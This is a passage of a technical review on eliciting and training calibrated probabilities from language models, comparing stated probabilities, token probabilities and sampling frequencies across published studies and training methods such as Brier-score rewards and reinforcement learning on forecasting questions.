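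Whether the third premise is true depends on how the answer is scored. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, reporting the believed probability is best. Suppose that a grader instead uses the plain distance between the number and the outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.35 and reports p then expects a penalty of

0.35(1 − p) + 0.65p = 0.35 + 0.30p

which is lowest at p = 0. An honest report of 0.35 has an expected penalty of 0.455, while a report of 0 has one of 0.35. Under this score, the pull towards the likeliest outcome returns even though the question asks for a probability. The same could happen if people rate a chatbot's answers and prefer numbers that sound decisive.

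A stated probability is also generated text, so it depends on how Wagner and Abend's imagined writer reports numbers. Statisticians publish forecasts, but so do campaign staff and columnists. Many of them round, and some write "90%" to mean that they are fairly sure. A base model that had learned their text perfectly would reproduce these habits. Asking for a number therefore removes the gap between belief and words caused by having to pick an outcome, but it can leave other gaps.

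### A sound method, or the only one?

The version of the paper's abstract published by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), under the title *Position*, calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", but the abstract of the preprint dated 13 May 2026 calls it "a theoretically sound method". The preprint's introduction also makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

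The argument shows that a good answer to a question about probability can be a good forecast, but not that asking is the only way to get one, which would require every other method to fail. Wagner and Abend themselves accept that token probabilities match event probabilities when the training text reports events completely and faithfully, as lists of daily temperatures nearly do. Base models' sampling frequencies were also well calibrated on trivia, which Nakkiran and colleagues could partly explain. The argument is strongest when a chatbot trained to give good answers is asked about an event whose outcome nobody knows yet.

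Wagner and Abend attribute the errors in current models' stated probabilities to limits in the models' reasoning or knowledge, and see no fundamental obstacle to fixing them with ordinary post-training. Correcting token probabilities, they argue, would require changing the training data or the loss. This is a good reason to prefer stated probabilities in the long run. But if models are also bad at reporting their estimates, a stated probability could reflect only part of the information a model has about an event.

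### Early tests on questions with known answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated probabilities with sampling frequencies in five chatbots. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and TruthfulQA's 817 questions about misconceptions. For the sampling frequency, they drew ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. For the stated probability, they asked the chatbot for its best guess and the chance that the guess was correct.

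The table gives the calibration errors. Tian and colleagues describe their measure as an average of squared gaps, so the figures should not be compared with those from other studies.

| Model | Trivia, sampled | Trivia, stated | Science, sampled | Science, stated | Misconceptions, sampled | Misconceptions, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
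| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated probabilities had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved Claude models. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the error on science questions for every model, to between 0.048 and 0.151. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, which has found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Having the models reason step by step before stating a probability did not improve calibration.

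The Brier scores were less favorable to stated probabilities. After Tian and colleagues rescaled both sets of numbers with a temperature, sampling frequencies scored better on trivia for every model except GPT-3.5. Claude 1, for example, scored 0.117 with sampling frequencies and 0.160 with stated probabilities. On the misconceptions, stated probabilities scored better for all five models. The two methods could select different answers, so the scores partly reflect how often each method's answers were right.

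Wagner and Abend cite this study as consistent with their analysis. It is, but it tested sampling frequencies because several of the companies hid token probabilities, and it covered questions with known answers, not questions about future events.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported worse results for stated probabilities. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, including mathematics, law and business ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 0.18 and an AUC of 0.63. GPT-3's AUC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

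When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about school mathematics, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but nobody could use the confidence scores to find the wrong answers because every score was the same.

Repeated sampling recovered much of the missing information. On the same mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after one reasoning trace had an AUC of 0.55, while agreement among the answers from five traces had an AUC of 0.93. Five traces take more computation than one, and separate lines of reasoning can expose mistakes that a single one can't. Even so, the model's sampled answers contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only problem.

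These results don't contradict those of Tian and colleagues. The chatbots in their main comparison answered without reasoning first, so repeated answers could agree simply because the model assigned one answer a high probability, even if it was wrong. Agreement between separate solutions to a mathematics problem is better evidence that the answer is right.

### Round numbers and extreme ones

Models released since then still tend to repeat a few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories and state its confidence in each choice. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. They found the same pattern on three other datasets and with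 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning.

Rounding by itself does little harm in the middle of the scale. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Rounding q to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 0.025, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected score. Near the ends of the scale, rounding can do much more harm under the log score, which is infinite if a forecaster rounds a 2% chance down to 0 and the event happens.

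Giving the same probability to very different cases is a bigger problem. Suppose a company wants software to handle only the film-review sentences on which the model is confident enough, and to send the rest to a person. Sending 23.6% of the sentences to a person gave an accuracy of 97.9% on those the software handled. Reaching 98% would require sending 39.7%, because the model stated no probability that would allow a cutoff in between.

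The stated confidences were also poorly calibrated. Across the four datasets, their calibration error averaged 0.235, slightly worse than the 0.223 that Merdjanovska and colleagues got by assigning confidences at random. The stated confidences had an AUC of 0.66, so they carried some information about which answers were right.

Models may also avoid the middle of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a study by Kamath and colleagues (2026) in which people and eight reasoning models judged everyday causes and effects on a scale from 0 to 100. People's answers were spread along the scale, while the models' tended towards the ends. Allowing the models to reason for longer made no significant difference.

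These habits depend on the task and the prompt. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's stated probabilities were well calibrated, though the prompt included market prices. Poor confidence estimates for film-review labels are therefore weak evidence about forecasts a model makes after reading the news and considering base rates. They do show that the question's wording alone doesn't guarantee a useful number.

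### Framing and consistency

*Hearsay or Fact?* also tested how stated probabilities change with new information. Each of its 240 items has a description, a claim about it, one sentence that makes the claim more likely and one that makes it less likely. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, for example, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival weakens that conclusion. The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some combinations used only half the items.

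Each model stated a probability for the claim before and after reading the new sentence. For all 15 combinations, the average change was in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. But in 13 of the 15, the probability moved 2 to 9 points further when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned" than with "Someone said that".

A smaller change after hearsay is reasonable, because an anonymous person may be wrong. The phrase "Someone said that" also made several models more likely to move in the wrong direction. This is harder to defend, because doubt about whether a festival is taking place should weaken its effect on the estimated chance of rain, not reverse it. The dataset has no correct size for each change, so nobody can tell from this experiment which wording gave more accurate probabilities. A forecaster who pastes news into a prompt should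 still expect the words that introduce it to affect the forecast.

Stated probabilities for related events may also be inconsistent with each other. Softmax makes the token probabilities for a prompt sum to 1, but nothing forces the numbers in a written answer to do so. Wagner and Abend note that someone has to check this separately. According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found that when models list several possible answers with a confidence for each, the confidences often sum to more than 1.

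Forecasts that are inconsistent in this way can always be improved. In the earlier example of the 2028 presidential election, a model gave 50% to a Democratic win and 55% to a win by anyone else. Subtracting 2.5 points from each gives 47.5% and 52.5%, which lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.00125 whoever wins. The gain is tiny because the original probabilities exceed 100% by only 5 points, and it grows with the square of that excess.

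Adjusting stated probabilities to sum to 1 does not make them accurate. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are consistent even if the true chances are equal. Token probabilities read from separate prompts can also be inconsistent, since softmax only makes probabilities sum to 1 across the possible continuations of one prompt.

### Words such as "unlikely"

A model can also state a probability in words. This suits ordinary conversation, but information can be lost because the writer and the reader may attach different numbers to the same word.

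*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though people disagree widely among themselves about that word.

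The probabilities that models and people assign to opposite words often sum to less than 100%. For "likely" and "unlikely", the total fell short by about 4 points for the models and 15 for people. The models were more consistent on this measure, but that consistency is of limited help to a reader who interprets the words differently. If a model writes "unlikely" for a 30% chance and the reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader's forecast is 10 points lower than the model's.

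Some models also have difficulty choosing a word for a known probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The predictions were presented as being about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was.

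The subject also affected the models' choice of words, so they could describe the same chance differently for a flood than for a restaurant. Giving them the probability, instead of having them estimate it from the simulated predictions, reduced this effect but did not fix their choice of words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is putting the probability into words. Six of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the best current systems may do better.

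Someone who can measure how a model uses probability phrases can correct for part of this mismatch. Tian and colleagues replaced each phrase with the share of answers that had been right when the model used it on other questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, this reduced the calibration error to 0.028, from 0.148 with people's interpretations of the phrases. The correction needs similar questions with known answers. Without them, asking for a number at least avoids the mismatch.

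### Does the number have to be the model's own belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have credences and, if so, whether researchers can measure them. They think it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can train a separate program that uses a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether the statement the model is processing is true. But a model could carry information about truth without representing degrees of confidence.

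Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three numbers is a reliable measure of credence:

- A stated probability is one sample from many the model could have written. Even if the model had a credence of 0.75, it might write "60%" in one run and "90%" in another.
- The sampling frequency changes with the temperature and other settings that the user controls. Using the settings from training would avoid this distortion, but there is still no account of why the frequency should match a credence.
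- Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to claims. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief.

A model's stated probability can vary from run to run, and averaging over many runs would reduce this problem. A person's reports of confidence also vary from one occasion to the next, and their average may be close to what the person believes. Keeling and Street allow that the same could be true of models, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees it.

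A perfectly calibrated model might still not be reporting its own confidence. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Lin and colleagues (2022) that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Such a model would write "70%" because a careful expert would, regardless of its own internal state. Researchers who want models to be honest about themselves therefore need to know whether the stated confidence matches an internal one.

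A forecaster often doesn't need to settle whether the model believes the probability it states. The Brier score uses only the forecast and the outcome, so a company that plans around a 35% chance of a new housing law needs the number to be accurate, whether or not the model believes it. A statistical weather model's forecasts are useful even though it has no beliefs about rain. Wagner and Abend's argument doesn't require the model to have credences either, because the beliefs it refers to are those of the imagined writer.

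If a model states probabilities by imitating human writers, a good record on one kind of question is weaker evidence about another kind where it imitates different people. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and publish numbers every day, so a model that imitates their writing could give well-calibrated chances of rain. The same model could be badly overconfident about elections if it imitates political columnists on that subject.

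### Asking for several options

Asking the model for a list of answers, each with a probability, gives more information than asking for a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains Verbalized Sampling, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025 to get more varied writing from chatbots. A prompt might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Software then picks a joke at random according to those probabilities, so users don't all get the model's most likely joke.

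The probabilities may contribute little to the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request scored 92.8% on coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 77.6%. A request that used the same format as that prompt but left out the probabilities scored 76.3%, so the format seems to have mattered more than the probabilities.

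The probability of a joke also has no outcome to be scored against. For a forecast, the options have to be events that can't happen together, and the list has to cover every possibility. For the housing bill, a model could write:

| Outcome by 30 June | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Passes without amendments | 15% |
| Passes with amendments | 20% |
| Fails in a vote | 45% |
| No vote takes place | 20% |

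The chance of passing is 35%, and anyone can check that the list sums to 100%. The list also shows that there may be no vote, which a model answering "Will it pass?" might not account for. Wagner and Abend note that listing options with scores is impractical for long outputs such as stories, which have too many possible versions.

*Hearsay or Fact?* tried a variation in which the model gave five estimates of the same probability and a weight for each. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 have a weighted average of 36%. The variation reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale for all 15 combinations of model and settings, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. For most of them, it also made the probabilities respond less to new information. Without correct probabilities to compare against, it is unclear whether the smaller responses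 were an improvement.

### Combining smaller judgments

A forecaster can ask the model for the components of a probability and calculate the final figure in ordinary software. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to news and other evidence that a system has already collected. The model first supplies a prior, the probability before considering any of the evidence, unless past data can provide one. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each outcome. The software turns these judgments into likelihoods and combines them with the prior using Bayes' rule.

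Suppose the prior for the housing bill is 35%, or odds of 0.54. A committee's approval is three times as likely if the bill is going to pass as if it isn't, and a party leader's criticism is half as likely. The new odds are

0.54 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.81

which is a probability of about 45%. If the system had found two articles based on the same report of the committee vote and counted both, the odds would be 2.42 and the probability 71%. LEAP therefore groups evidence that has a common source and keeps one item from each group. A user can also remove any item and see how the forecast changes.

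Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with having the same model read all the evidence at once and write a forecast. LEAP was more accurate for all five models they tested. Its Brier score was clearly better for three of them, almost identical for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2. On a smaller set of questions used for closer analysis, LEAP reduced the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088 and the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206.

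Without the prior, LEAP's calibration error rose to 0.213 and its Brier score to 0.281, both worse than when the model simply read everything. Giving the same prior to the model that read everything lowered its calibration error to 0.151, so about a third of LEAP's gain in calibration could come from the prior alone. Some of the questions were research tasks with fixed answers, so the results are less direct evidence about forecasting. But LEAP's advantage grew as the time between collecting the evidence and learning the outcome increased from 7 to 60 days.

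A Bayesian network extends this approach to events that depend on each other. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each event gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes. According to Chen and colleagues, Nafar and colleagues (2025) used language models to fill in these tables for networks whose structure was already fixed, which is most useful when there is little data for estimating the probabilities.

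For example, a model might state a 60% chance that a committee approves the bill, a 55% chance that an approved bill passes and a 5% chance that a rejected one does. The chance of passing is then

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.35

Probabilities calculated from one network are always consistent with each other. For example, the chance that the committee approves the bill and it then passes can never exceed the chance that the committee approves it. The forecasts can still be wrong if the diagram is wrong or the model supplies bad numbers for the tables. Wagner and Abend recommend this direction and suggest that reasoning models could work out the networks' structure as well as the numbers.

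### Averaging over the digits

The tokens of a stated probability have probabilities of their own, which can provide finer detail than the rounded number. Merdjanovska and colleagues take a two-digit percentage and, instead of keeping only the digits the model wrote, average over the digits it could have written:

estimate = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is 0 or 5 with probability 0.5 each. The tens contribute 70 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.4 = 74 and the units contribute 2.5, so the estimate is 76.5%, whereas the model's written answer would have been 70, 75, 80 or 85.

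The calculation treats the two digits as independent, although a language model chooses the second after seeing the first. This dependence would not matter if the overall probabilities of the units digit were known, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But a company's software usually gives only the probabilities of the units digit that follow the tens digit the model wrote. Suppose the model writes a 7 first with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit averages 2.5 after a 7 but is always 5 after an 8. The units should then contribute 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5, and the correct average is 77.5%. The formula would give 76.5% if the model wrote a 7 and 79% if it wrote an 8. These errors are small because the tens digit accounts for most of the number.

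This use of token probabilities is compatible with Wagner and Abend's position because it averages over the numbers a model might report and does not treat the probability of writing "Yes" as the chance that the bill will pass. An ideal model would give nearly all its probability to the best number, leaving little to average. The method is useful because real models often divide their probability among several round numbers.

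On the film-review sentences, digit averaging increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. A company could then reach 98% accuracy by passing on 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. Averaging the stated numbers from four separate runs gave similar results on the four datasets but took four runs instead of one. Unlike digit averaging, it also works when a company hides token probabilities. Digit averaging barely changed the calibration error, from 0.235 to 0.234. If a model writes numbers around 95% for answers that are right much less often, averaging those numbers gives a more precise figure that is still too high.

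## Can training turn either kind of probability into a sound forecast?

Wagner and Abend make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. This exception is broader than it may seem, because a developer can train a model's probability for the token "Yes" to serve as that estimator.

### Training "Yes" on what happened

Suppose a developer collects questions about past bills, each with the news from before the vote, and fine-tunes a model to predict "Yes" if the bill passed and "No" if it failed. Suppose also that 35 of 100 bills that looked equally promising from the news passed. As with the coin tosses, the cross-entropy (log loss) is lowest when the model's probability matches the share in the data. The best token probability for "Yes" is therefore 0.35, which is the event probability.

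Pretraining uses the same loss, but the next word in pretraining text may be only a columnist's guess. In the developer's data, the vote determines the next word, so the data are the complete and faithful reports that Wagner and Abend say token probabilities need.

If the developer instead rewarded correct answers to the same questions, the best policy would again be to write "No" every time.

| Output | Training signal | Best output for a bill with a 35% chance |
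|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | Reward for a correct answer | "No" every time |
| "Yes" or "No" | Log loss on the actual outcome | A token probability of 0.35 for "Yes" |
| A number | Brier or log score of the number | "35%" every time |

A token trained this way differs little mathematically from a separate estimator. When the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A developer who adds a separate forecasting output to the network would normally use the same formula, with that output's score in place of d.

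*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to fine-tune token probabilities when the developer knows the right distribution. The first is to calculate target probabilities for every token. If the answers 12, 15 and 20 should have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 half the time, and a 2 should follow that 1 with probability 0.4. The second is to draw many sample answers from the distribution and train on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Nobody knows the true distribution for a vote, so a forecaster can only use something like the second method, with the actual outcome as the only sample for each event.

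### Token probabilities before and after training

Dai and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of untrained token probabilities on future events, using 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Three open-weight models wrote a rationale and then answered "Yes" or "No", and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of those two tokens. They also had the models state probabilities.

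| Model | Brier score, token | Brier score, stated | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | AUC, token | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.119 | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.230 | 0.111 | 0.664 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.619 | 0.633 |

The token probabilities had much worse Brier scores than the stated probabilities, and Llama's did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. But the token probabilities ranked the events about as well as the stated ones did, so they contained similar information about which events were more likely, on a badly distorted scale.

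Dai and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,824 earlier questions. They added a new output for the probability and trained with a log loss on outcomes and a second loss based on human forecasts. Given only the question, the model had a Brier score of 0.140 and a calibration error of 0.060. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.146, but ranked the events much better, with an AUC of 0.723 against 0.650. The small model probably gained a lot from learning how often questions of each kind resolve "Yes".

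These results narrow the case against token probabilities. Wagner and Abend say a correction would require changes to the data. Fine-tuning on outcomes is one such change, and a few thousand resolved questions may be enough. Their objection still applies to the token probabilities of an ordinary chatbot, which has had no such training.

The training covers one kind of question and prompt, so the token probability of "Yes" may not be a good forecast for other kinds. And if the model reasons before answering, a log loss on the final word doesn't improve the model's reasoning. A developer can improve it by scoring the whole response, which usually means reinforcement learning on a stated probability.

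### Rewarding a correct answer and an accurate confidence

When a model answers a question and states its confidence, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the confidence at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

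Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward for that answer by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. Adding the reward for correctness raises the first answer's average to 0.36 and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.

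Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the Brier score with the log score does not work here. The 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, so the absurd answer would still score higher. It would also beat any other answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. This loophole doesn't exist when the question is whether a housing bill will pass, because the model can't choose an easier event to forecast.

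They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUC, other sets |
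|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, average token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier trained with log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier term, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

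The second row is consistent with a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The separate classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA, but it required training and running a second model. Token probabilities again ranked answers well despite being far too high.

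The improvement carried over only partly to other questions, where the calibration error was 0.21. That is less than half the error of the model trained for correctness alone, but it is still large. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

### Why the best model writes 67% every time

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train stated confidence without reinforcement learning. Their method reads the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for 0 to 100 at the point where it writes its confidence. If the token for i% has probability qᵢ, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

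Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. Li and colleagues call it the tokenized Brier score.

Suppose the answer has a chance η of being right. The expected loss is then

η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ (η − i/100)²

The first term doesn't depend on the model's choice of number. The sum is an average of squared distances from η, so it is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest η. If η is 0.667, the best model gives "67" a token probability of 1. Splitting the probability 70–30 between "67" and "66" would make the average forecast exactly 66.7%, but it would slightly increase the expected loss.

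A model trained this way should put all its probability on one number, even when it is unsure what the chance is. If its information makes the chance equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the probability of the event is 70%. Writing "70%" every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while writing "60%" half the time and "80%" the other half has a worse expected score of 0.22. The spread over number tokens is therefore an error to remove and does not measure the model's uncertainty about the chance. Averaging over digits can help with existing models for the same reason, since the average of 60% and 80% is the number the model should have written.

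A different loss would give the same tokens a different meaning. If a developer used ordinary cross-entropy to train the model to write "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one, the best model would write "100%" 66.7% of the time. Each stated number would be useless on its own, but the probabilities the model assigned to the two numbers would be calibrated.

Li and colleagues tested ConfTuner on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on HotpotQA and testing on that and four other question sets. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Mistral model. For a Qwen model, it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and the error on HotpotQA itself was still 0.421. The proof identifies the best possible output, but training may end far from it.

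### Reinforcement learning on real events

Reinforcement learning on forecasts uses events that resolved after a model's training data ended, so the outcomes are available for scoring but weren't in that data. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions accompanied by earlier news headlines. The reward was the negative Brier score of the probability written in the model's answer.

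Training with a proper score did not prevent overconfidence. When the model was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, and no added safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Some were exactly 0 or 1, even when the model had written that it might be missing something.

GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. This division is harmless in many tasks, but it distorts a proper score.

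Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of a model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. Both are equally far from the true probability, so neither should have an advantage. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the 90% forecast and 0.09 for the 70% forecast. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.49. The 90% forecast's penalty is therefore 0.08 lower in 80% of cases and 0.32 higher in the other 20%, so the two forecasts have the same average penalty.

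Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps equal to 2, so the rare large loss no longer counts for more than the frequent small gain. The higher forecast now scores 2 higher four times out of five and 2 lower once, so training pushes the model towards 90%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the target that this kind of training aims for when the groups are large. It divides the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.16, so the target is

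(0.8 / 0.04) / (0.8 / 0.04 + 0.2 / 0.16) = 0.94

The target changes as the model's forecasts change. Ye and colleagues note that the distortion can also flatten forecasts, though in their runs it made them too extreme.

Removing the division fixes the problem. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% with, 68% without). In the Polymarket experiment, removing the division reduced the share of forecasts in the top and bottom tenths of the probability range from 39.3% to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

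These experiments support Wagner and Abend's view that ordinary post-training can improve stated probabilities. But they also show that a standard algorithm can undo the effect of a proper score, a problem that accuracy alone would not reveal.

Repeating questions during training can also make forecasts too extreme. Each event has only one outcome, and a model that remembers it scores best by stating 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question once, in chronological order. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends stopping training early for a similar reason. Fine-tuning the probability of "Yes" with log loss carries the same risk.

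### How much the training helps

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score as the reward and had software write the questions from news articles. They point out that optimizing this reward has, in expectation, the same objective as training directly on the likelihood of the outcomes. However, reinforcement learning also changes the reasoning that leads to the number. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for news itself, at several dates before each event resolved.

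| Model trained | Training data | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market prices, 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated questions | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events, at 3,965 event dates | 230 events, many with several options | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |

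The last row adds the squared errors for all the options, so its scores can reach 2 and are not comparable with those in the other rows.

Training improved the forecasts, but some of the models started from weak scores. Qwen3-32B's original score of 0.247 is barely better than forecasting 50% every time. The 14-billion-parameter model's score of 0.190 comes from combining seven runs, though a single run of a model trained with modified GRPO did almost as well, at 0.192. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Market prices were still far more accurate than any of these models.

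Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a test with a stronger starting point. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. On Metaculus's scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Always forecasting the previous tournament's base rate would have scored 22.3.

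Mantic's model describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen and gives each a weight. Software then uses them to calculate the final probability that the event happens before the deadline. Without this tool and Mantic's research for each question, training improved the score by only 3 points instead of 7.

Better forecasts can come from finding better evidence or from drawing better conclusions from it. To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set.

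| Model making the forecast | Brier score with articles found before training | Brier score with articles found after training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| After training | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Most of the improvement came from how the trained model turned evidence into probabilities. That change improved the score by about 0.06 with either set of articles, while the better articles improved it by about 0.015. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, so its searches had become more useful in general. The crowd's forecasts still gave the actual outcomes about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the trained model's did.

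### Open questions and unfamiliar ones

Some forecasting questions, such as who will become a country's next prime minister, have no fixed list of answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles and trained the 8-billion-parameter model OpenForecaster to answer with a name or place and state its confidence in that answer.

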